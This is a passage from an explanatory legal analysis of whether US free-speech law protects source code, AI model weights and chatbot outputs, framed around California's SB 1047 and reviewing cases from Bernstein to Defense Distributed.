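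Rozenshtein (2024), one of the three professors, had already replied to that warning in April. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* argues that the decisions on source code do not extend to weights. It also explains why the Bernstein case comes up so often. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, represented Bernstein and still presents his case as a landmark, and "code is speech" has become part of how Silicon Valley sees itself. People could therefore invoke the idea against SB 1047 without citing the decision or checking what the court had held.

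In its August letter on SB 1047, Mozilla argued that outsiders can test open models more easily, and cited its earlier comment to the federal inquiry in a footnote as support.

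## What did Bernstein and the later code cases decide?

American courts have accepted since the 1990s that computer code can be speech, but most of the decisions accepting this have also let the government regulate what the code does. *Bernstein v. United States*, which Rinehart and Miers cited against SB 1047, favoured the publisher more than any other federal appeals decision on code, but the court withdrew it less than five months later.

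### Snuffle and the export licence

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. Encryption turns a readable message into one that only a person with the right key can read. Snuffle worked character by character, so two people could use it during a live conversation. Bernstein built it around a one-way hash function, a formula that turns an input into a short output of fixed size from which nobody can practically recover the input. He did this partly to make a political point. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which he thought was absurd because a programmer could easily turn a hash function into an encryption system.

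Bernstein described the method in a paper with equations, in two programs in the language C, and later in plain English instructions. The programs were source code, the text that a programmer writes and other programmers can read. Before a computer can run source code, a program called a compiler has to translate it into object code, the ones and zeros that operate the machine. Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything as it stood, because Bernstein had left out the hash function.

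He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, the code or the instructions. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's page *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, the rules also required him to register as an arms dealer. He sued in 1995, and that June the department conceded that it did not restrict the paper.

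Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she found that source code was speech, and saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. In December she struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. The government then moved regulation of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, and in August 1997 Patel struck down the Commerce Department's new rules for the same reason.

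Under those rules, posting encryption source code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Sending code abroad on a floppy disk required a licence, but sending the same code in a printed book did not. Officials decided each application by asking whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

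### The panel's reasoning in 1999

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. On 6 May 1999, a three-judge panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), and Judge Betty Fletcher wrote the opinion. To challenge the licensing rules as a whole, Bernstein had to show that they gave officials wide discretion and were closely enough connected with expression to create a danger of censorship. The discretion was obvious, but it was harder to decide whether encryption source code is expression.

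Fletcher answered the question by looking at how cryptographers work. Bernstein had submitted statements from experts who said they use source code to explain methods precisely and to let colleagues test them, and the government had offered nothing to contradict this. One expert, Harold Abelson of MIT, gave the example of an ancient method for finding square roots. The square root of X is defined as the number that gives X when multiplied by itself, but that definition doesn't explain how to find it. The method starts with a guess, averages the guess with X divided by the guess, and repeats until the answer is good enough. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5 and then to about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. Abelson wrote the method as a short program, which a trained reader can learn from directly. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code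 as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

The government replied that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. It said it was regulating this function and had no interest in the ideas. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run a computer until somebody compiles it, and that programmers write it in a form people can understand. More importantly, she rejected the argument that a small amount of function cancels the protection that expression would otherwise have. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give the government power to license speech.

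Fletcher then tested the licence itself against *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required licensing systems for expression to set a short deadline, allow prompt review by a court, and place the burden of justifying a ban on the censor. The encryption rules lacked a firm deadline and any judicial review, so she held them unconstitutional without deciding whether the third requirement applied. The government claimed it had no interest in suppressing ideas, but she reasoned that a court need not consider a rule's purpose when the rule gives officials unlimited discretion over who may publish.

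### What the panel left open

Fletcher emphasised that her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, and in a footnote she declined to say whether object code deserved the same protection, since Snuffle included none and the court had no evidence about it. She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, which left open whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. In practice, the judgment reached further than her reasoning, because Patel's order covered all encryption software and related technology. Fletcher left the order in place because separating the invalid parts would have meant rewriting the regulations line by line.

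Judge Myron Bright cast the second vote for the majority. He agreed that programmers communicate through source code, but he also saw merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to review the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, called encryption source code "a building tool". He accepted that academics such as Bernstein use it to convey ideas, but wrote that nearly everyone else has no interest in discussing the code and just wants to keep messages private. He therefore thought that exporting code was normally conduct and that Bernstein could not challenge the whole regulation. Nelson would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, a claim Nelson thought might well succeed.

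The majority had the stronger argument on the evidence, because the government gave the court no facts about how often people use source code expressively. But Nelson was considering everyone who uses code, while Fletcher was considering the people who read it. For a program with a few expert readers and millions of users, the two approaches can lead to opposite results, and later judges have continued to disagree about which to follow.

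### The withdrawal, and what authority remains

EFF (1999) reported that the government had asked for a rehearing before a larger group of the court's judges. On 30 September the court agreed, and the order by Chief Judge Hug (1999) in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* withdrew the panel's opinion.

The rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. The case went back to Patel, who dismissed it in October 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. Bernstein was free to publish mainly because the government had changed its policy.

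The panel's opinion therefore binds nobody. Judges may still learn from its reasoning, and Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, called it "nonetheless illuminating". Patel's rulings remain in the law reports, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges. A lawyer challenging SB 1047 in a federal court in California could have cited these opinions as persuasive authority, but they wouldn't have obliged the judge to treat code as speech.

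An older Ninth Circuit decision on software, *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), remains in force and favours the government. Two men had sent a bookmaker a disk with a program for recording, analysing and quickly erasing illegal bets. The court upheld their convictions and rejected their First Amendment defence because they knew that the bookmaker would use the program in his crimes. The government can therefore make little use of the decision against a person who publishes software for general use and doesn't know who will misuse it.

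### Karn and Junger

Two other Americans challenged the encryption rules in the same decade. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier containing the source code of several encryption programs. The department let him export the book but not a disk with the same code. Karn sued in Washington, and in March 1996, a few weeks before Patel's first ruling, Judge Charles Richey ruled against him.

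In *Karn v. Department of State*, Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code. He held that the rule was content-neutral because the government cared about how easily foreign intelligence targets could encrypt their messages, not about what the code expressed. He then upheld the rule under the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, the draft card case, and declined to second-guess the government's judgment about the danger to national security. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after authority over encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, so no higher court ruled on his reasoning.

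Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but not an electronic copy. Fromer (2001) noted in a Harvard Law Review comment, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*, that exports to almost every destination needed a licence.

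Junger lost in the district court, where Judge James Gwin found that encryption source code mostly transfers a capability and rarely communicates an idea. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that decision in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share what they know and think about programming. Unlike Fletcher, he did not limit this holding to one profession's use of code.

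Martin then said that rules aimed at the function of source code should face intermediate scrutiny, because code both expresses ideas and operates machines. This gave code less protection than Bernstein had won from the Ninth Circuit panel, but the government still had to produce evidence. Quoting an earlier Supreme Court decision, Martin wrote in *Junger v. Daley* that the government "must demonstrate that the recited harms are real, not merely conjectural". He found too little evidence in the record to decide whether national security outweighed the free exchange of code. The Commerce Department had also just changed its rules, so he sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

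*Junger* is the strongest surviving federal appeals decision supporting the idea that code is speech. It binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but not in California.

### DeCSS in New York and California

The next disputes concerned DeCSS, a program that removes the encryption from DVDs. Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, wrote it with two other programmers in 1999, and copies spread quickly. Film studios and the body that licenses DVD encryption sued in New York and California to make people take it down.

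In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the source and object code of DeCSS on the magazine's website with an article about it. Eight film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal law that forbids supplying technology designed to get around copy protection. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to remove the program and stop linking to other sites that carried it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld both parts of the order.

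Judge Jon Newman accepted that code is speech when it conveys information to a person who can read it. Judge Krause has summarised his opinion as distinguishing three kinds of communication by a programmer. Communication with the computer is never speech for First Amendment purposes, even though it uses language. Communication with an ordinary user of the program may or may not be speech. Newman relied here on the Second Circuit's decision a year earlier in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, which concerned software that gave users instructions to buy and sell currency futures, marketed by its sellers as instructions to follow automatically. Communication with other programmers is speech, and Newman included object code because some programmers can read that too.

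The studios won because Newman found that the law applied to DeCSS for its ability to instruct a computer to unlock a DVD, not for what it could teach a programmer. He compared the program to a skeleton key. The order was therefore content-neutral and faced intermediate scrutiny. It also stopped programmers from reading the code on Corley's site, but Newman considered that effect incidental. He did not require the studios to prove that no less restrictive measure would have worked.

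This part of *Corley* is the most difficult for anyone who publishes code, because a person cannot post a working program for readers without also supplying it to people who only want to run it. Newman let the government ban publication because of the people who would run the program, even though the ban also cut off its readers, as long as the government had a good enough reason. But if a program's value to readers always protected it, anyone could distribute any harmful program by pointing out that an expert might learn from it.

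In California, the DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses the encryption system, sued dozens of people under the state's trade secret law. One of them, Andrew Bunner, had found DeCSS through an online discussion and posted it so that users of the Linux operating system could play DVDs. A trial judge ordered him to stop. A state appeals court reversed that order in 2001 as a prior restraint on speech, and the California Supreme Court reversed the appeals court on 25 August 2003.

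In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, Justice Janice Rogers Brown agreed that the First Amendment applied to the program, but she found the order content-neutral because its purpose was to protect a trade secret regardless of any message. She applied the US Supreme Court's test for such orders, which is slightly stricter than ordinary intermediate scrutiny and requires that the order burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. She also held that the order was not a prior restraint, since the trial judge had issued it because of earlier unlawful conduct and not to censor content. She reached the same result under the free speech clause of California's constitution.

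But Brown had assumed that DeCSS still contained a trade secret, and she sent the case back for the appeals court to check. In February 2004 the appeals court found that the program had spread so widely that there was probably no secret left. It threw out the order, ruling that it burdened more speech than necessary and was an unlawful prior restraint. Bunner won because of the facts about DeCSS rather than a special rule for code.

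Federal judges have continued to follow *Corley* on the copyright law. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), the appeals court in Washington considered a challenge by Matthew Green, a computer security professor, and Andrew Huang, an inventor who wanted to sell a device for editing protected video. The court held that the law targets the act of breaking digital locks, and that it is not content-based merely because someone has to read the code to see what the code does. It applied intermediate scrutiny and found that the challenge would probably fail.

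### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Roman Storm's case raised the question of whether the government can prosecute a developer for what other people do with his software. Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools cryptocurrency deposits and lets users withdraw the money to new addresses, so outsiders cannot easily link withdrawals to deposits. In August 2023 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They said criminals, including North Korean hackers, had moved more than $1 billion through the service.

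Storm argued, among other things, that the government was punishing him for writing and publishing code. On 26 September 2024, three days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges. Relying on *Corley*, she accepted that code can be expressive but held that using it to make a computer carry out a task is not protected speech. She added that the charges would survive intermediate scrutiny even if that use were protected.

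On 6 August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business and could not agree on the other two charges. He then asked Failla to set the conviction aside. Two weeks after the verdict a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime, but this was a statement of policy, not a constitutional rule.

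The case has less bearing on publishing software than its publicity suggested, because the prosecutors' evidence concerned a business with a website, investors and a plan for profit as well as a published program. A trial judge's ruling also binds no other court. But the ruling shows that in 2024 a federal judge could still reject a "code is speech" defence by using the distinction Newman drew in 2001.

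### Defense Distributed and the 2026 test

Defense Distributed is a Texas company that publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered it to stop supplying the files to the state's residents. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient was a licensed manufacturer. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued.

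On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously ruled against them. The company had told the trial court that all computer code is protected expression. Krause rejected this argument in her opinion. She agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can apply to code, but required anyone claiming its protection to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent gets no First Amendment scrutiny.

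To decide whether code qualifies, a judge in the Third Circuit must now look at its technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Krause considered the musical score in *Junger* a poor analogy, because playing music is always expressive and a score can't carry out a practical task by itself. She instead borrowed an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had observed that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the idea of doing so, though nobody has a constitutional right to do it.

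The company had also argued that its files were information and that distributing information is speech. Krause compared the files to navigation charts, which are full of information but which courts have treated as technical products, more like a compass than a book. She also noted that the First Amendment does not completely protect manufacturers from liability when defective code in their products causes damage.

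But the company lost because its complaint was too vague, not because the court decided that files for printing guns fall outside the First Amendment. The complaint listed file types from design models to plain text about gun laws, without explaining which the New Jersey law covered or what they communicated. The trial judge invited the company to add these details, and it refused. A publisher who explained how other engineers study and modify its files might do better under the same test.

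Commentators disagreed about whom the decision helped. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that it had improved technology companies' chances of getting First Amendment protection for their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a post in the University of Richmond's law and technology journal, described it as both a new test and a new obstacle. Each view is reasonable, depending on what the decision is compared with. It improved publishers' position in the Third Circuit, which had never before held that code could be speech, but it was less favorable to them than *Junger*.

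The company's lawyers have asked the US Supreme Court to settle that difference. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) describes the dispute as being about when a judge should consider what code does. Under *Junger*, source code counts as speech from the start, and its function matters only when the judge decides whether the government has justified the restriction. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the code's function can end the case before the government has to justify the restriction. The choice of rule determines who has to produce evidence, so a state that passed a law on speculative fears might lose under *Junger* but win in New Jersey without defending those fears.

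New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition, but the justices asked for a response, according to the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The state filed its opposition on 25 November. The petition is still pending. It also raises an unrelated dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas, so the justices could hear the case without deciding the question about code.

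### What an opponent of SB 1047 could claim

The table sets out the restriction in each case and the test that the court used.

| Case | Restriction | Level of scrutiny | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (trial court, 1996) | Export licence for code on disk | Intermediate | Government won; appeals court later sent the case back |
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Export licence for source code | None chosen; prior restraint rules | Publisher won; opinion withdrawn |
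| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Export licence for source code | Intermediate | Sent back for a new decision |
| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Court order against posting and linking to DeCSS | Intermediate | Film studios won |
| *Bunner* (California Supreme Court, 2003) | Court order against posting DeCSS | Similar to intermediate, slightly stricter | Order valid if a trade secret existed; overturned in 2004 |
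| *Green* (appeals court in Washington, 2022) | Ban on tools for breaking digital locks | Intermediate | Government won at a preliminary stage |
| *Storm* (trial court, 2024) | Criminal charges over a cryptocurrency service | None; intermediate in the alternative | Charges went to trial |
| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Ban on distributing files for printing guns | None reached | Government won; petition pending |

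No court in these cases applied strict scrutiny to a restriction on code. Judges who decided which level of scrutiny to apply usually found that the government was concerned with what the code did, and they chose intermediate scrutiny or something close to it. No surviving appeals decision in the group strikes down a statute or regulation for restricting code. Bunner won in 2004, but against a court order directed at one person rather than a statute or regulation.

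An opponent of SB 1047 could still have drawn sound arguments from these cases. The First Amendment covers source code that people write to share ideas with other programmers, and code does not lose that protection merely because it also operates a machine. In 2024, an opponent could have cited *Junger* and *Corley* for this, along with *Bunner*, a California decision that binds state judges there but not federal ones. The opponent could also have argued that the government needs evidence of real harm to restrict such code, as Martin had demanded of the Commerce Department.

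The best argument in *Bernstein* rests on *Freedman* and the other Supreme Court cases that Fletcher relied on, which remain good law even though his opinion was withdrawn. Under those cases, a state may not require speakers to get permission from an official with unlimited discretion. An opponent who thought SB 1047 worked like a licence should have cited them and shown which official would issue the permission, and by what standard.

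Rinehart claimed too much for *Bernstein*, because in 2024 the Ninth Circuit had no opinion in force that recognised code as speech. The court had also never recognised the "constitutional right to code" that Miers invoked. In *Bernstein*, Fletcher protected a scientist's right to publish source code without a discretionary licence, but she did not consider whether the state may impose safety duties on a company that builds and runs software. *Corley* weighs against a broader right, because Newman held that instructing a computer is not speech.

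Opponents also got little help from the cases on files that people cannot read. Fletcher left object code undecided, and Newman protected it only because some programmers understand it. To extend that protection to model weights, they would have needed to show that someone can read ideas in the weights too.

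## Are model weights expression in the way source code is?

Model weights are probably not expression in the way source code is, at least for the very large models that SB 1047 covered. Judges protected source code because people write it and other people learn from reading it. Nobody writes a large model's weights by hand or can learn an idea by reading them. But the opposing arguments are better than the bill's defenders sometimes acknowledged. Courts protect many things that people cannot read in raw form, and developers shape a model deliberately even though they don't choose the individual weights.

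### One rule in code and in weights

The comparison with source code works in some ways and fails in others, as a small example shows. Suppose a program should return 1 when a number x is above 3, and 0 otherwise. A programmer can write "return 1 if x > 3 else 0", and anyone who knows a little programming will see the rule.

An artificial neuron, the small calculating unit that makes up most AI models, can do the same job with two numbers. Give it a weight of 10 and a bias of −30, a bias being a constant that the neuron adds. The neuron multiplies x by 10, subtracts 30, and puts the result through a formula that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

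output = 1 / (1 + e^(30 − 10x))

At x = 2 the output is about 0.00005, and at x = 4 it is about 0.99995. These round to 0 and 1, so the neuron matches the source line. The two differ only near the threshold, where the neuron's output rises gradually, from 0.5 at x = 3 to about 0.73 at x = 3.1.

Someone who knows the formula can also read the two numbers. Dividing 30 by 10 gives the threshold, and the size of the weight shows how sharply the output rises there. With a weight of 1 and a bias of −3, the threshold would still be 3, but the output would climb only from 0.27 at x = 2 to 0.73 at x = 4. An engineer could choose 10 and −30 by hand and use them to explain the rule to a colleague. Weights can therefore communicate an idea, so being numbers does not disqualify them as expression.

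The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion such numbers. Reading one every second would take about 12,800 years. The main obstacle, though, is that weights are hard to understand a piece at a time, which is how programmers read long programs. In the small example the reader knows what x stands for, but most neurons in a large model take their input from thousands of other neurons that nobody has labelled, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A person could not say what a weight of 10 in the middle of Llama means without working through much of the rest of the model. Llama 3.1 would not have been a covered model under SB 1047. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* put its training at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half of the bill's threshold.

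Rozenshtein made a similar comparison in April 2024, printing a short Python program for a toy model next to a list of weights. He observed that a beginner could follow the program, while a skilled engineer could find no meaning in the list.

### The case against protecting weights

Salib and colleagues based their argument on authorship and readability. Bernstein and Junger wrote their programs themselves, whereas no engineer chooses whether a particular weight in a large model is 0.0005 or 0.0006. Salib made the same point in his 2024 law review article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, where he wrote that generative models "write their own code for producing outputs". On readability, the three professors noted that some of the world's leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin interpreting a medium-sized model.

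The professors then applied the test from *Spence v. Washington*, which looks at the speaker's intent and the audience's understanding. The student in that case had hung a flag with a peace symbol from his window in May 1970, days after National Guard soldiers killed four students at Kent State University. He won because people who saw the flag at that time were very likely to understand his point. The professors argued that weights fail both parts of the test because no engineer intends any number in the file to convey a message, and a person who opened the file would not find one.

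The professors compared weights to object code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes the same comparison and reaches the same conclusion, but it overstates *Bernstein* by saying that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. Judge Fletcher left that question open in *Bernstein*, and Judge Newman later protected object code in *Corley*. The comparison therefore helps the professors only if engineers cannot read weights the way a few programmers can read object code.

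Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous AI, thought courts would probably protect the algorithms that train and run a model. Engineers write these in Python, discuss them with each other and teach them in graduate courses. Mark and Scher compared AI development to designing a skyscraper. The plans for its lift shafts and fire exits communicate ideas between engineers and builders, but the First Amendment does not protect the exits themselves. They acknowledged that critics would find a language model harder to divide up than a building, since its working parts also produce its language. SB 1047's release rule applied to the model, so a developer that had to withhold one could still have published its training program and a paper explaining the method.

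### How much the developer chooses

The usual answer to the authorship argument is that people make decisions at every stage before the weights exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and EFF described these decisions in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), filed in a federal lawsuit about a chatbot. A developer selects the training data and often pays people to label it. It may write a specification of what the model should and should not say. It then hires reviewers to grade draft answers by its own standard and trains the model further on their grades. For example, a company could tell reviewers to reward answers critical of abortion and mark down answers about how to get one. The two groups argued that a developer can have a speech interest in the result without exact control over each answer. Cable companies engage in speech when they choose which channels to carry, although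 they don't write the programmes.

Paradis applied similar reasoning to the weights. Copyright law protects a person who selects and arranges other people's writing, and the Supreme Court has treated editing as expression for half a century. He gave the example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC's. The two would give very different answers, so the weights must reflect some of each developer's point of view. He asked when, in the process of turning speech into weights, the speech loses its protection.

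A dog breeder also makes many deliberate choices, some of them matters of taste, but few people would call a puppy's DNA the breeder's speech. Paradis has a better claim than the breeder because a model, unlike DNA, is made from writing and answers in sentences. His claim is strongest for a model built to express an outlook, like his Fox News model. It is weaker for the general-purpose models that cost over $100 million to train, because their developers want them to be able to produce nearly anything. Salib and colleagues gave the example of ChatGPT calling Paul the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject.

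Some of the best-known cases of a company putting a view into a chatbot relied partly or entirely on ordinary text given to the model, rather than on its weights. CDT and EFF cited the chatbot from Elon Musk's company X that kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which they attributed to instructions from the company's programmers. Paradis discussed Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew historical figures with implausible diversity. Google had apparently been rewriting users' requests before the model saw them, although he thought this was meant to correct biases in the model itself. A company could publish such written instructions without releasing the model's weights.

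### Whether *Spence* is the right test

A more technical objection to the professors' use of *Spence* is that the Court designed the test for conduct, to decide whether an act such as hanging a flag is enough like speech to count. Judges don't apply it to novels or films. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a case about who could march in a parade, the Court said that protection does not depend on a narrow message that can be put into words, because otherwise the First Amendment would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

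According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the plaintiff in the chatbot lawsuit argued that speech requires an intention to convey something, and that a machine has no such intention. The company replied that its chatbot produced "pure speech", so the court did not need to look for a particular message.

Paradis argued that a file can be speech even if people can't read it directly. Nobody can read the pits on a CD or the pulses in a fibre-optic cable, but the government could not ban a song by banning the disc. This defeats the simple argument that nothing can be speech if people need a machine to make sense of it. However, a CD plays the same song for everyone, while weights produce different output for different requests, and usually not the text they were trained on. Paradis conceded that weights abstract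 their source far more than ordinary compression does and generally don't convey a definite idea. He thought neither fact mattered under existing law. That is hard to accept entirely, because in his examples of discs and digital images, a person eventually hears or sees what another person made.

Dropping *Spence* would also not be enough for a publisher of weights to win. A court would still have to decide whether to treat a file of weights like books and films or like machine parts, and it would have no tradition to follow. Under the Third Circuit's test in *Defense Distributed*, the publisher would be at an initial disadvantage on use and purpose, since most people who download weights want to run the model.

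Rozenshtein allowed for an unusual case in which publishing the weights is itself the message, as when somebody posts them to protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but he thought the state could still win if its reason for the restriction was important and had nothing to do with the protest. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) would also be a difficulty for such a publisher. In that case, which concerned law schools that restricted military recruiters, the Court held that conduct is not expressive merely because the people engaged in it explain its meaning separately. Someone who came across a protester's weights on a website would need the accompanying statement to know that posting them was a protest.

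### Sharing weights as a way to share findings

Fletcher held that Snuffle's source code was protected because cryptographers showed that they used source code to exchange ideas. AI researchers could offer a court similar statements about weights. If a team reports that a little fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, other scientists can check the claim much more easily with the altered weights than with a written description. Mozilla, CDT and their co-signatories were concerned about "scientific dialogue" when they warned against export controls in 2024.

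Rozenshtein replied with Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. The best way to explain the padlock may be to hand it over and let the other person take it apart. But everything communicates information about itself, and if that were enough for protection, the First Amendment would cover all objects and all conduct. On this view, a colleague who is given a model's weights learns by experimenting on them, as she would with the padlock, and the paper she writes afterwards is speech.

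The comparison with scientific data is harder to dismiss. A seismograph's raw trace means little to most people, and nobody composed it, but a state that banned publishing earthquake readings would surely face a First Amendment claim. The Supreme Court has described facts as the starting point for much of the speech that advances human knowledge. Rozenshtein accepted that the law might protect scientific data and that weights resemble a compressed version of their training text. But he distinguished weights from such data by their main use, which is to make a computer do something.

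Whether model weights are expression depends on whose use counts. Rozenshtein would treat code as speech only when its expressive function outweighs its practical one. His view is closer to Nelson's dissent in *Bernstein* than to Fletcher's opinion, which looked at what expert readers did with the code. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) go further in *Securing the Weights* and say that people do not use weights to communicate, so sharing them is conduct. This is true of nearly all downloads but overlooks researchers who share a modified model so that others can check a result. A court could protect those researchers without holding that weights in general are speech. But few of them would have been developers under SB 1047, since an academic laboratory can rarely spend $100 million on training.

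Opponents of regulation can also defend weights as tools for expression, whether or not the weights themselves express anything. In the opinion article *California and other states are rushing to regulate AI* (2024), the free speech group FIRE compares AI to the printing press, which it says the government can no more regulate than the words on the page. The law does protect tools to some extent. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because the state had singled out the press. But printers still pay ordinary taxes and obey fire codes, so FIRE's claim is too broad. Salib and colleagues agreed that AI models are tools for expression, though they also have other uses, such as designing proteins, and that tools receive some protection, but less than speech itself.

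### Reading the weights and watching the model run

The claim that nobody can read weights could become false as the science advances. Interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, has progressed since the professors wrote in June 2024. Most of that work examines a model's activity, which changes with each input, rather than its weights, which are fixed once training ends. In the small example, reading the weights means looking at 10 and −30 and working out the rule. Watching the activity means feeding in x = 4 and seeing the neuron produce 0.99995.

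In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how they had traced part of the activity inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity representing Texas before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced that activity with its equivalent for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method explains what the model does with a given prompt, and the researchers could not have learned how it answers the Dallas question by reading through the file of weights.

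OpenAI researchers came closer to reading weights in work published in November 2025. They trained small models with most weights forced to zero, which left so few connections that a person could follow some of them. In one case, they traced how the model chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program. They had to build these models specially, and the models were much less capable than commercial ones of the time. The work suggests that weights are unreadable partly because of how companies train models, and that a neural network need not be unreadable.

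Neither result yet overturns the professors' premise for the models that SB 1047 covered. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that researchers who study the inside of AI models still largely do not understand how the models work. In *Corley*, Newman protected object code because a few experts could read it, so opponents would have a good argument if engineers learned to read large models directly. The authorship problem would remain. A forester can read a tree's age and its dry years from its rings, but the rings are not a message from anybody. DeCSS was different because its object code came from source code that Johansen and his collaborators had written.

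### The theory that a model's answers are speech

Because the weights are poor evidence of expression, some opponents have looked to what a model produces with them. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, did this in 2026 in remarks that the blogger Zvi quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He wanted lawyers to get beyond "'code is speech' copium", meaning a comforting delusion, and thought it should matter a good deal that the technology is a language model. This argument bears on SB 1047 because the bill would have kept a model off the market partly for what it might tell somebody, such as how to make a biological weapon. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib argued that safety rules have to target outputs, since nobody knows how to write a rule for safe weights and regulators can only test what comes out. But he denied that these outputs are anyone's protected speech. Atkinson,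 Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, agreed because models have no intentions, and added that users cannot have a free speech right to receive something that is not speech.

A federal judge in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is speech in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case in which CDT and EFF filed their brief. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died following months of conversations with one of its AI characters. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive information, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) should qualify. The parties settled in January 2026, as Branum (2026) noted in *If AI Outputs Aren’t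 Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Corbin Barthold of the think tank TechFreedom criticized the ruling that March in *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026). He pointed out that the Supreme Court had protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from China by post, and argued that the text's effect on the reader matters, not who wrote it. He also thought that any human choice, however far back, was enough, since Pollock did not know where each drop of paint would land. The argument about readers is the stronger of the two because it does not require finding an author for a chatbot's answers, although the propaganda in the Supreme Court case did have human authors. It supports a public right to receive a model's answers more readily than a right to receive its weights, since, as Rozenshtein observed, most people use these models over the internet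 and never need the weights.

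## Is training a model an act of expression, or conduct the state may regulate?

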